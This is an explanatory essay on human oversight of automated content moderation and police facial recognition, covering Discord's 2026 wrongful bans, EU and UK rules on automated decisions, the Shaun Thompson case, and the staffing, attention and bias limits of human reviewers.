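Discord, a chat service with more than 200 million monthly users, admitted in July 2026 that its safety system had wrongly banned thousands of people for posting images of chessboards, spreadsheets and Minecraft inventories. In *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*, Dellinger (2026) describes a user who reported being permanently suspended for alleged CSAM over a Minecraft screenshot.

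Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026) quotes Discord's explanation of a bug in its moderation system. Discord compares uploads with known harmful material, and pictures that are only similar can also match. When the system finds a match, it is meant to pause the user's uploads until a member of the Trust & Safety team has examined the picture. The bug made the system ban the account instead, and it also stopped the ban from ending automatically when a reviewer rejected the flag.

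The matching went wrong, as Discord knew it sometimes would. The software then imposed a ban instead of the intended pause, and the reviewer's verdict did not lift it. Nothing in the company's account suggests that reviewers misjudged the pictures. The writer at Windows Central found it hard to imagine anyone looking at a Minecraft inventory and deciding on a ban, and according to Discord, no one did. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of AI failures, also records that upload restrictions turned into bans and that cleared accounts stayed banned.

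Discord's statement also contains a small contradiction. The company wrote that a person "always reviews flagged content before any action is taken", but the system pauses uploads before the review, and a pause is an action. Discord was describing provisional action as review before action. The difference hardly matters when the pause is short, but the bug turned the pause into a ban, so the system imposed the heaviest penalty before anyone had reviewed the content.

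The faults lasted from May until early July. Discord counted about 8,200 banned accounts through roughly the end of June and another 200 over the following weekend, though PetaPixel's *Discord Banned Around 8,200 Users for Posting Inoffensive Images of Grids* (2026) includes the 200 in the larger figure. Discord acknowledged that it should have caught the problem sooner. A simple daily count of accounts that reviewers had cleared but that were still banned would have caught it sooner, because that count should always be zero. Discord says it has since restored everyone, although Windows Central mentions a reader's note on the company's post that disputes this.

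PetaPixel reports a Reddit user's guess that Discord uses perceptual hashing, which might explain why grids were flagged, and includes a description of the method from Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator. The software turns a picture grey, shrinks it, divides it into squares and records how bright each square is compared with its neighbours. A chessboard and a spreadsheet might look much alike after this. If this is the cause, the errors were clustered among people who share a certain kind of picture, as they could have been in Apple's design.

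### What European and British law requires

Several laws in Europe require a person to take part in particular decisions, at different points in the process, but no single rule requires a person to check every flag.

| Rule | Decisions covered | Human part | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | A person takes part in the decision, with exceptions | May 2018 |
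| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | The same | A person steps in on request; stricter for sensitive data | February 2026 |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | Complaints about a platform's restrictions | Qualified staff supervise the outcome | February 2024 |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Action on a remote biometric identification | Two people confirm separately, with exceptions | December 2027 |
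| AI Act, Article 26(10) | Police searches of recorded footage for a suspect | A court or similar authority approves the search, with an exception | December 2027 |

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Closing an account that someone depends on may well meet that threshold, though removing one holiday picture probably doesn't. An organisation may still automate a decision with such effects if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, state their view and contest the result. By default, then, a human reviews the decision before it takes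 effect, while under the exceptions the review happens on appeal.

Courts have treated decisions as automated even when a person was formally involved. Uber told the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that its staff had reviewed the cases of drivers whose accounts it had deactivated for suspected fraud. In April 2023 the court found that the staff's role was little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated. That December, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a detector's score could count as the decision if reviewers nearly always follow it.

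Article 22 does not govern police work, but a separate EU directive on law enforcement has a similar rule. It lets national law allow automated decisions as long as that law guarantees at least the right to human intervention.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law with a looser rule. It defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. A reviewer who clicks "confirm" on every flag has no real influence, so the decision would still count as solely automated. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they tell the person affected, let that person respond and challenge the decision, and offer human intervention. For a typical account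 ban, British law therefore accepts human review on appeal. The stricter rule still applies to sensitive data, which includes biometric data used to identify someone.

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, requires platforms to give users at least six months to complain, free of charge, about decisions to remove their content or suspend their accounts. Under Article 20(6), platforms must decide these complaints under the supervision of suitably qualified staff and not by automated means alone. In the Al-Shifa case, Meta let a classifier score settle the appeal, which this rule would forbid if the complaint came from a user in the EU. The rule does not clearly require a person to read each complaint, because a few employees could supervise a model that handles thousands. Article 20 also exempts small companies, as well as services that don't spread material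 to the public. The owner of the beach photograph could not rely on it if the photograph sat in private cloud storage.

The AI Act goes further than any of these for biometric identification at a distance. Article 14(5) forbids the user of such a system to act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national law may waive the requirement for a second person in policing, migration, border control and asylum where legislators consider it disproportionate. Police are the most likely users of the technology, so the exception could cover most of the uses the rule was meant for.

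The invented platform could send every flag to two such people and act only when both confirm it. If their mistakes were independent, they would both wrongly confirm 0.25% of the harmless items (0.05 × 0.05), or about 250 a day instead of 4,995. They would also both confirm only 81% of the flagged targets instead of 90%. The gain shrinks quickly if both people see the same misleading resemblance, or if the second knows what the first decided.

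Under Article 26(10), police who search recorded footage for a particular suspect or convicted person must get approval from a court, or from an authority whose decisions a court can review, either beforehand or within 48 hours. They don't need approval for the first identification of a possible suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. They may never base a decision that has adverse legal effects on a person solely on the system's output. The rules for live cameras are stricter. Since February 2025 the Act has banned police from using live identification in public places except to find certain victims and missing people, to prevent a serious threat such as a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects of listed serious crimes. The Act does not apply in Britain, where London's watchlists of thousands of people would be hard to fit into those exceptions.

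Both articles were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed the duties for this kind of system to 2 December 2027. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review.

### The scanning rules that lapsed and returned

In the EU, scanning private messages for CSAM needs its own legal basis because privacy law protects the confidentiality of communications. A temporary exemption from 2021 allowed companies to scan voluntarily, but it expired on 3 April 2026 after member states and the European Parliament failed to agree on an extension.

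The proposal returned to Parliament in July under pressure from the centre-right European People's Party. Opponents needed 360 of 719 members to reject it at that stage and fell short, according to The Brussels Times' *European Parliament approves e-privacy exemption for child-abuse investigations*. Parliament did narrow the exemption, excluding communications to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied" (The Brussels Times, *EU approves temporary law for online platforms to resume child abuse detection*). The member states accepted this on 23 July, and the rules were to take effect three days after publication. They last until 3 April 2028 while negotiations on a permanent law continue, according to Bicer's *EU reinstates temporary rules allowing online child abuse detection* (2026).

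The change rules out client-side scanning, in which software on the phone examines a message before encrypting it. bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"* notes that the old exemption had permitted this. It also reports that companies may forward suspected cases to the authorities only after a person has verified them. The 2021 regulation required human confirmation only before a company reported new images or suspected grooming, not material already identified as abuse. A company could therefore report a hash match that nobody had opened, but it would need a person to check the beach photograph, which only a classifier had flagged, before reporting it.

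### The stop of Shaun Thompson

On 23 February 2024, the Metropolitan Police's cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a 39-year-old Black community worker, to a picture of his brother. Page (2026) explains in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the brother was on the watchlist while on bail for a suspected serious assault on Thompson himself. Officers told Thompson that he was wanted. When he declined to give fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him, according to the High Court of Justice's *Press Summary* (2026).

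Accounts differ on how the stop ended. Ball writes in *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute* (2026) that photographs of Thompson's passport on his phone satisfied the officers. Thompson says in Big Brother Watch's *Responding to today's judgment* that his bank cards and passport didn't convince them that the technology was wrong. Both accounts may be true of different moments in the half-hour stop.

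The case shows a weakness in reviewing a face match before acting on it. Brothers can look alike to both software and people, so an officer who compares the same two pictures is likely to repeat the software's mistake. A name or a document is independent evidence, but officers usually have to stop the person to get it. The force describes its procedure as review before action, but the check that mattered for Thompson came only after officers had stopped him.

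Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, took the force to court, and on 21 April 2026 the High Court dismissed their claim. They argued that the force's September 2024 policy left officers too much freedom to decide where to put cameras and whom to look for, and so lacked the clarity the European Convention on Human Rights requires. They did not argue that live face recognition is unlawful in itself. The judges found the policy clear enough. It limits deployments to three situations: hotspots for crime or missing people, protective security operations, and places where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person will appear. It also sets criteria for watchlists and requires senior officers to authorise each use.

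According to Page, the force finds crime hotspots by laying a grid of hexagons over London, scoring each one on three years of crime data and picking those in the top quarter for the local command area. The claimants objected that officers could also draw on "operational experience". The court took this phrase to mean the force's collective knowledge, not one officer's hunch.

The case did not test the officers' check of alerts. The policy under challenge was newer than the one in force when officers stopped Thompson, and the claimants did not dispute that using the cameras was proportionate. In a commentary on the ruling, Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues list five matters the judges mentioned but could not decide, including racial discrimination and whether officers follow the policy in practice. They want an independent regulator to ask, for instance, who checks that officers still have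 reasonable suspicion when a face match prompts a stop. They also report that the force paid Thompson an undisclosed sum. Thompson has said he will appeal.

In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police in a case brought by the campaigner Ed Bridges. Part of the force's defence was that officers checked each match before acting. The court accepted that this was an important safeguard but held that it did not fulfil the force's legal duty to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased. The judges observed that people also make mistakes, particularly when identifying faces.

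Regulators can examine what police forces do in practice, which the 2026 claim did not ask the court to do. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection authority, audited five forces in England and Wales and made 107 recommendations, according to Biometric Update's *UK police widen live facial recognition deployments despite opposition*. The regulator gave Greater Manchester Police a "reasonable" rating for live cameras but only a "limited" one for searches of stored images. The force had no policy for using the national police database for these searches and had not defined who does what. A force with these gaps would struggle to show that the right person had reviewed a match.

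### Whether oversight rules make flawed systems acceptable

After the ruling, the Metropolitan Police's commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, defended the cameras by saying that trained officers review every alert before anyone acts. In the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, he also cited 12 false alerts in a year, none of which led to an arrest. Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms at the University of Michigan's School of Information, objects to arguments of this kind in general. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world that prescribe human oversight. Some restrict solely automated decisions, others insist that officials keep their discretion, and others ask for "meaningful" human input.

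Green argues that all of these oversight policies assume people can do the job, which the evidence does not support. Studies of people working with algorithms find that they often follow bad advice and override good advice, and training or explanations have not reliably fixed this. He argues that the policies therefore do harm, because a promise of oversight lets an agency adopt a system that the public would otherwise reject as too inaccurate or too intrusive, while the system's faults remain. When something goes wrong, the official who confirmed the output takes the blame, and the vendor and the managers who chose the system avoid it.

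London's records give the objection some support. If the force's 2026 entries mean what they appear to mean, the review that Rowley called crucial caught none of the false alerts before an officer approached the person. Green's point about blame also applies, because an officer in the street who trusts a match has no way to know how the force chose its threshold.

The first argument for keeping the requirements is that without them, companies would have a strong financial incentive to stop checking every flag, which is expensive. Meta is already replacing some reviewers with AI. Although the invented platform's reviewers are far from perfect, they prevent 95% of the wrongful restrictions that the detector alone would cause.

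The rules also give people something to enforce. Uber's drivers could challenge their deactivation because Article 22 existed and the company's review fell short of it. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, adds that a person may be included for reasons other than accuracy, such as giving someone a hearing or taking responsibility. The three scholars share much of Green's worry about careless rules, and want lawmakers to state which purpose the person serves and provide what that purpose needs. By that standard, the DSA's complaint rule is better than a promise only that someone will look at each flag, because it specifies when a person must be involved and that they must be qualified, though it is vague about how much they must do.

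Green would also keep people involved, but he would move the burden of proof to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. A democratic body would then approve or reject the proposal. This seems right for police cameras, which a force can still decide not to deploy. It is harder to apply to platforms, which receive too much material to do without detectors. A platform could still produce evidence that its oversight works by testing its review process before relying on it. Discord's bans suggest one check, which is to upload a chessboard image, have a reviewer reject the flag, and see whether the account is restored.

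## Giving reviewers enough time and attention

Reviewers protect people only if they reach each flag in time and look at it properly. The half minute per flag assumed so far is enough for a quick look at a picture, but a conversation or a post that depends on context takes longer. At one minute each, the invented platform's 108,900 daily flags take 1,815 hours to review. If each reviewer works six productive hours in a shift, the platform needs about 303 reviewers on duty every day. If each works 220 days a year, it has to employ about 500.

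Six hours is less than a full shift because people take breaks, attend meetings and wait for work. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021), which describes the simulator Facebook used to plan its review queues, notes that productive hours often fall short of hours worked. It suggests estimating the gap from periods without mouse or keyboard activity.

### When flags arrive faster than people can review them

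Say the platform has only 278 people on duty, enough for 100,000 flags a day. Each day it falls another 8,900 flags behind:

tomorrow's backlog = today's backlog + new flags − capacity (or zero, if that is negative)

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes capping the time an institution's examiners spend on review. It applies the same formula to hours of work and warns that a cap does not stop the backlog from growing. By Little's law, a basic result about queues, the average wait equals the backlog divided by the number of flags that reviewers finish per day. After 30 days, the backlog is 267,000 flags and the wait is 2.7 days. After a year, a new flag waits more than a month.

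If reviewers take flags in order of arrival, the shortage eventually delays every flag. Suppose review helps only if it happens within 24 hours. The backlog passes 100,000 after about 11 days, and from then on every flag is reviewed too late. Reviewers still finish 100,000 flags a day, so a productivity report would look fine, but end-to-end recall has dropped to zero. A platform that can review only 92% of its flags therefore does much better if it deliberately leaves the other 8% unreviewed.

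There are several ways to choose which flags to leave unreviewed. The table assumes that reviewers confirm 90% of the real targets they see, and that a slightly higher threshold lowers the detector's false-positive rate from 1% to 0.9% and its recall from 90% to 88%. Ranking uses the same detector's scores, and reviewers drop any flags that remain at the end of the day.

| Response to the shortage | Flags reviewed a day | Detected targets lost before review | Targets confirmed within 24 hours, of 10,000 |
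|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the order of arrival | 100,000 | 0 | 0 after about 11 days |
| Review a random sample | 100,000 | about 735 | about 7,440 |
| Raise the threshold | 98,710 | 200 | 7,920 |
| Rank by score | 100,000 | about 175 | about 7,940 |
| Hire 25 more reviewers | 108,900 | 0 | 8,100 |

Of the deliberate ways to reduce the number of flags reviewed, random sampling misses the most targets because it discards correct and wrong flags at the same rate, though it still lets the operator estimate precision. Raising the threshold and ranking by score drop nearly the same flags, but when few flags arrive, ranking lets reviewers work further down the list, while a fixed threshold leaves them idle.

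Hiring confirms about 160 more targets a day than ranking does, or roughly six for each new reviewer, compared with nearly 29 for each existing reviewer. That gain is hard to justify for spam but probably worthwhile for child abuse. The second model from the previous section would reduce the work much further, to 28,530 flags and about 80 people, but it would also drop some correct flags.

Hiring exactly enough people for the average day would still leave long waits, because flags don't arrive evenly. Makhijani and colleagues simulated moving a queue to a group of reviewers in Texas who had 1,660 hours available. The move raised their work from 1,601 hours to 1,653, or from 96.4% of their available time to 99.6%, and the average time to a decision rose from 189 seconds to 1,343. Because the waits are simulated, the exact figures matter less than the steep rise as reviewers approach full use.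 The platform's 303 people would be busy 99.8% of the time. It would need 314 people to bring that down to 96.4%.

Spare capacity also determines how long reviewers take to clear the backlog from a surge. If they can handle 110,000 flags a day and 108,900 normally arrive, they can clear only 1,100 flags from the backlog each day. If breaking news or deliberate flooding added 50,000 flags in one day, reviewers would need 45 days to catch up.

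### Which flags come first

Facebook's queues rank flags by more than the detector's score. Makhijani and colleagues describe a "review value", which estimates how many bad experiences a review would prevent relative to the time it takes. The value rises with the severity of the suspected violation and the predicted number of views. According to *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024), when a reviewer becomes free, the system picks a queue that suits the person's language and other skills, then assigns them the flag with the highest value.

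Ranking queues strictly by importance can leave the lowest-ranked ones with little or no review. In one simulation, always clearing the most important group of queues first gave the highest total value when reviewers were scarce, but reserving fixed shares of reviewers' time for different groups did better when there were more reviewers.

Under this kind of ranking, the beach photograph may stay near the bottom of the queue permanently, because few people will see a private family picture. If the platform has blocked the picture until a reviewer clears it, the block will stay in place as well. The review value measures the harm that a real violation would do while waiting for review, but not the harm of restricting something harmless.

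One remedy is to let priority rise with time. Facebook's team simulated a formula for flags that might become urgent:

priority = probability of escalation + α × a term that grows with waiting time

A larger α meant fewer flags missed their deadline, but urgent ones waited longer. An operator that restricts people before reviewing their flags needs a term like this, or a separate queue for people it has already restricted.

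### Staffing hate speech review on Twitter

Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, estimated how many reviewers a platform would need. From all 375 million public tweets and retweets posted on Twitter, now X, on one day in September 2022, they sampled 540,000 original tweets covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three native speakers labelled each tweet. On average across the languages, 0.29% were hateful under Twitter's policy, or about 225,000 new tweets a day. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Twitter removed less than the remaining 20%, because that figure also includes tweets deleted by users, which the data can't separate out.

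No detector in the study could find most of the hateful tweets without also flagging many harmless ones. The best detectors ranked hateful tweets near the top, and on average about half of them were in the highest-scoring 3.2% of tweets. These averages imply that roughly one in 22 tweets in that group is hateful. That is too few to justify automatic removal, but the ranking narrows the search for human reviewers.

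The researchers then simulated moderators who work down such a ranking. The number of tweets they can cover in a day is

tweets covered = moderators × tweets per hour × hours per day ÷ moderators per tweet

In the baseline, a moderator checks 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day, and three moderators check every tweet, so each additional moderator lets the team review about 267 more tweets a day. The ranking score is the detector's hatefulness score multiplied by log(1 + engagement), where engagement is the number of likes, replies, retweets and quotes a tweet collects in its first ten minutes. The logarithm stops a few viral tweets from crowding out more hateful ones. The simulation assumes that moderators recognise every hateful tweet they review and remove it before it collects more engagement. The main outcome is the share of engagement with hateful tweets that these removals would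 prevent, which is a stand-in for exposure.

To estimate the effect of current staffing, the researchers used the moderator counts Twitter published in 2023 and assumed that 31% of moderators worked on hate speech, the same as its share of manual decisions in 2024. They estimated that these moderators would prevent an average of 24.5% of exposure to hate speech across the six languages with published counts.

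In the next table, average precision measures how well the best detector ranked hateful tweets above others, with 1 as a perfect score. The study reports the total number of moderators and the costs for English, for German, and for French and German combined. The other staffing and cost figures are estimates calculated from those numbers and the study's hourly wages.

| Language | Share of tweets | Average precision | Exposure prevented by reported staff | Moderators to prevent 80% | Yearly cost |
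|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 27.6% | 0.11 | meaningful | about 1,100 | about $66 million |
| French | 1.6% | 0.31 | meaningful | about 440 | about $20 million |
| German | 0.7% | 0.12 | meaningful | about 470 | $21 million |
| Spanish | 6.7% | 0.28 | near zero | in the total below | in the total below |
| Arabic | 6.6% | 0.08 | near zero | in the total below | in the total below |
| Portuguese | 5.4% | 0.21 | near zero | in the total below | in the total below |
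| Indonesian | 2.9% | 0.08 | no count published | in the total below | in the total below |
| Turkish | 2.2% | 0.02 | no count published | in the total below | in the total below |
| Last five together | 23.8% | | | about 19,600 | about $295 million |
| All eight | 53.7% | | | 21,665 | about $400 million |

The total cost would be 7.9% of Twitter's 2021 revenue. Moderating English alone would cost 1.3%, compared with a maximum fine of 10% of turnover under Britain's Online Safety Act. The researchers conclude that hate persists because of how platforms allocate resources rather than technical limits. That is convincing for English, French and German. But about nine in ten of the moderators would work in the other five languages, and the researchers attribute the high total mainly to Arabic and Turkish, where detection works worst. For those two languages, a better detector might achieve more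 than hiring thousands of people to read badly ranked tweets.

Preventing people from seeing hateful tweets costs less than finding every one. Two-thirds of hateful tweets got no engagement in their first ten minutes, while the 11% with the most engagement received 80% of the total. To review 80% of all hateful tweets, regardless of how many people saw them, Twitter would need to employ 26,654 moderators and spend 16.6% of its revenue.

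Tonneau and colleagues call their staffing estimate an upper bound, mainly because it assumes three people check each tweet. With one person per tweet, preventing 80% of exposure would take 7,222 moderators and 2.6% of revenue. But other assumptions make the estimate too low. If moderators are paid for eight hours but review for six, having three people check each tweet would take about 28,900 moderators and 10.5% of revenue. The estimate also leaves out the cost of training and management.

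The most doubtful assumption is that moderators never miss a hateful tweet they review. Even the study's trained annotators agreed only moderately on what was hateful. If each of three moderators independently missed 30% of hateful tweets, a majority vote would catch 78% of them, and the 80% reduction in exposure would shrink to about 63%. Experiments on attention suggest that moderators could miss that many.

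### Long shifts

During the Second World War, British radar operators searching for submarines missed more and more signals as their watch went on, even though they were well trained and motivated. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in a laboratory. Volunteers watched a pointer step around a clock-like dial for two hours and reported whenever it moved two steps at once. Detections fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on the attention of tank crews. In many later experiments, at least half of the loss came within 15 minutes.

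Researchers still disagree about why people detect fewer targets the longer they watch. Signal detection theory distinguishes between a person's sensitivity, which is the ability to tell targets from everything else, and their criterion, which is how much evidence they want before reporting a target. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, reports that some early experiments pointed to lower sensitivity and others to a stricter criterion. A third possibility is that people look away or think about something else. The cause matters because a stricter criterion reduces false alarms as well as detections, whereas lower sensitivity does not have that benefit.

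Mackworth's volunteers waited for a brief signal they could miss by blinking, whereas a content reviewer has to decide on every flag and the picture stays on the screen. Comparing faces is closer to what reviewers do. *Understanding face matching* reports that over long sessions people can get worse at noticing when two faces belong to different people, while their accuracy on matching faces stays largely stable. Time pressure also makes them worse at spotting mismatches. A tired or hurried officer may therefore confirm correct alerts about as reliably as before but accept more false ones.

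Time pressure is also the easiest way to hide a staff shortage. The platform's 278 reviewers could clear all 108,900 flags if they spent 55 seconds on each instead of 60. This would remove the backlog from the records, which would not include any additional mistakes the reviewers made.

### Rare targets and rare mistakes

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. When half the images contained a target, people missed 7% of the targets. When only 1% did, they missed 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that in other laboratory studies, untrained people missed 40% or more of targets that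 appeared in at most 10% of images.

For a reviewer, prevalence is the share of flags in the queue that are targets, which is the detector's precision. A more precise detector therefore sends fewer wrong flags and also makes reviewers less likely to overlook the right ones. On the platform, 8% of flags are right. If reviewers there missed 30% of targets instead of the assumed 10%, they would confirm 6,300 a day rather than 8,100.

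Some kinds of violation can be very rare even when reviewers see many violations overall. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of trials from a baggage-screening game with 78 forbidden items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players detected items that appeared more than 1% of the time at a rate of 92%, but the rate was only 27% for the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who often sees nudity but almost never sees terrorist recruitment might likewise miss the recruitment because it is so rare, though a game is weak evidence about trained employees.

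With police cameras, mistaken alerts are the rare event, at about one in 200 in London. Papesh and Goldinger (2014) studied this situation with pairs of face photographs in *Infrequent identity mismatches are frequently undetected*. When half of the pairs showed different people, participants missed about 25% of the mismatches. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* reports that they missed nearly half of them when only 10% of the pairs showed different people.

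If London's officers made errors as often as these participants, they would accept about half of the false alerts as correct. The force's yearly figures include ten false alerts, six of which led to a conversation in the street. That is too few to test the idea, and an officer may approach someone precisely because the match looks doubtful.

Other experiments have not reproduced the loss of accuracy. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* cites two studies that found no significant difference in performance between frequent and rare mismatches. There is more consistent evidence that people shift their criterion when most pairs match, answering "same person" more readily.

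Feedback may explain some of the disagreement. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes face-matching experiments in which the effect appeared only when participants learned after each answer whether they had been right. Experts and novices who looked for abnormal blood cells showed the same pattern. People learn from feedback how rare the targets are, and they adjust to that.

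Reviewers seldom find out whether a flag was correct, so the 30% miss rate may not apply to them. They might even make the opposite error and confirm too many flags. In experiments where people sorted items along a continuous scale without feedback, they widened a category as its members became rare. Similarly, a moderator who sees fewer and fewer threats might start to confirm flags on remarks that are merely rude. Applying hate speech rules leaves more room for this shift than searching for a tool in a photograph.

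### After many false alarms

People often respond more slowly or with less effort to unreliable alarms, which safety researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Most flags on the invented platform are wrong, so a reviewer has good reason to expect a flagged item to be harmless. Reviewers have to clear every flag in their queue, but they can close one after only a glance.

Vigilance experiments offer indirect evidence. People responded more slowly when they were less certain about when a signal would come. People who started with rare signals also did worse later than people who started with frequent ones, even when both groups then saw signals equally often. If this applies to review, an operator that improves its detector will not get the full benefit at once, because its reviewers will still expect most flags to be wrong. It would also be a mistake to train new reviewers on the queue with the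 highest share of false flags.

### Results from people at work

Most of these figures come from volunteers in laboratories. The best test of professionals comes from breast screening. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* recounts how researchers slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into a hospital screening service's normal work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists then read all 100 cases in one session, where half showed cancer. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, one of the researchers suggests that rarity may explain about half of the cancers that screening misses. He stresses that the team picked the cases for the study, so the 30% does not measure the hospital's usual performance.

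Airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, a laboratory study from January 2026. Like content reviewers, radiologists and screeners inspect one image after another for a living. But they search for a small object in a complex picture, whereas a content reviewer often sees the whole item clearly and has to decide whether it breaks a rule.

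In a laboratory study, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 members of the public search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and tracked how often their minds wandered. The researchers attribute most missed rare targets to mind wandering. This would help explain why telling people to concentrate does so little.

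### Breaks, rotation and bursts of frequent targets

Of the ways to sustain attention, breaks have the longest research record. In Mackworth's experiments, a half-hour rest or a telephone call reduced or removed the decline in performance. Feedback on performance did too, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. In a 1958 experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced missed targets and the slowing of responses.

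Breaks that frequent take up about a tenth of working time. If they came out of the six productive hours, the platform would need 337 people on duty instead of 303. The extra staff would be worthwhile if the breaks kept reviewers' recall from falling from 90% to 80%, because reviewers would then reject another 900 correct flags a day. It is uncertain whether breaks help content reviewers that much, because the experiments used brief signals and fixed watches.

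Rotation, or regularly switching reviewers between kinds of material, has weaker support. The research on breaks gives some reason to expect a benefit, because rotation also interrupts a monotonous task, but reviewers who switch queues are still working. Each switch also brings new rules and a new mix of targets. An operator could test rotation cheaply by rotating half of its reviewers and comparing their errors with those of the other half.

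Wolfe's group tried seven ways to reduce how often people miss rare targets, including slowing their responses and having two people search together. Only one increased detection: short bursts of frequent targets with feedback on whether people had been right, followed by longer stretches of rare targets without feedback. People kept expecting frequent targets during those stretches, but they also raised more false alarms.

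On the invented platform, that side effect could outweigh the gain. If bursts raised reviewers' recall from 90% to 95%, they would confirm 450 more targets a day. But if the same change in attitude raised their error rate on harmless items from 5% to 7%, they would also wrongly confirm about 2,000 more harmless items a day. Bursts make sense where there is a second check before any serious action, but much less sense where the reviewer's decision is enough to close an account.

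Another version of this is to spread the known targets through the day. In the January 2026 study, people searched for a letter T among Ls, and they missed fewer when the researchers scattered trials with known targets and feedback among the rest. When there were two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often each kind appeared in these extra trials. A platform would therefore need seeded examples of every kind of violation it wants to catch, which it could also use to measure reviewers' accuracy. In breast screening, though, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting such cases did not lead to more detections than having two people screen each image. Having a second reviewer check every flag would double the platform's work to 3,630 hours a day.

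Giving reviewers misleading feedback is riskier. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammography experiment in which researchers exaggerated how many targets participants had missed. The participants overcorrected and became too willing to report a cancer. An employer that did this would also be deceiving its reviewers about their own work.

### Disturbing material and the number of available reviewers

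Some material harms the people who review it. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had caused post-traumatic stress disorder and other conditions. On the invented platform, each of the 303 reviewers sees about 30 of the 9,000 correct flags a day, or about 6,600 a year over 220 working days. If these are images of child abuse, viewing so many is a heavy burden even for a reviewer who makes no mistakes.

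Distress also reduces the number of flags that people can review. If the platform limits each person to four hours of such material a day, it needs 454 people on duty instead of 303. If 40% of its 500 employees also leave each year, and each replacement takes eight weeks to recruit and train, the vacancies reduce its capacity by about 6%, nearly as much as the shortage that made its backlog grow without limit. An operator that treats support for reviewers purely as a welfare expense will underestimate how much it helps maintain review capacity.

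Tonneau and colleagues warned their 36 annotators about harmful content and let them withdraw. Moderators who depend on their wages can't withdraw so easily, and the study's cost estimates don't account for people who burn out and leave.

Some remedies for inattention worsen reviewers' exposure to disturbing material. Ranking by severity puts the most disturbing items at the front of the queue, where the same few specialists may see them all day. Bursts of frequent targets add to the exposure, and using milder targets instead may not work if people improve only on the kinds they practise. Rotation spreads the exposure among more people without reducing the total. Hash matching reduces it because an operator can act on a known image without anyone looking at it again, but human review then no longer protects against errors in the list of known images.

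Operators can also change how the material looks. In 2019 Google researchers tested greyscale and blurred images with people reviewing real content. Greyscale significantly eased the emotional impact, but reviewers found fully blurred images hard to work with. In 2020 Das, Dang and Lease reported that interactive blurring, which lets viewers uncover only as much as they need, could reduce the emotional impact on crowd workers without making them slower or less accurate.

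Greyscale seems the better starting point because it costs almost nothing and leaves shapes visible. It removes cues that some decisions need, such as the difference between blood and spilled paint, but reviewers lose little if they can restore the colour with one click. Most of the 99,900 harmless items should not require it.

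## Showing the flag without steering the verdict

Even a rested reviewer with plenty of time may defer to information shown alongside the flagged item, such as the detector's score, a label like "match" or a colleague's earlier verdict. This information is useful evidence, but a reviewer who has already read it is no longer an independent check on it. Accepting a machine's suggestion without weighing the evidence for oneself is called automation bias, and a colleague's verdict can have much the same effect.

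### Changed willingness and changed ability

A label can shift a reviewer's criterion, lower their sensitivity, or do both. Signal detection theory estimates the two from recall and the false-positive rate:

sensitivity d′ = z(recall) − z(false-positive rate)

criterion c = −½ × (z(recall) + z(false-positive rate))

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, with 50% at 0, 84% at about 1 and 16% at about −1. A higher d′ means the reviewer tells the cases apart better, and a lower c means the reviewer says "match" more readily. Better pictures or more time may restore sensitivity, but a shifted criterion calls for changing what the reviewer sees before deciding.

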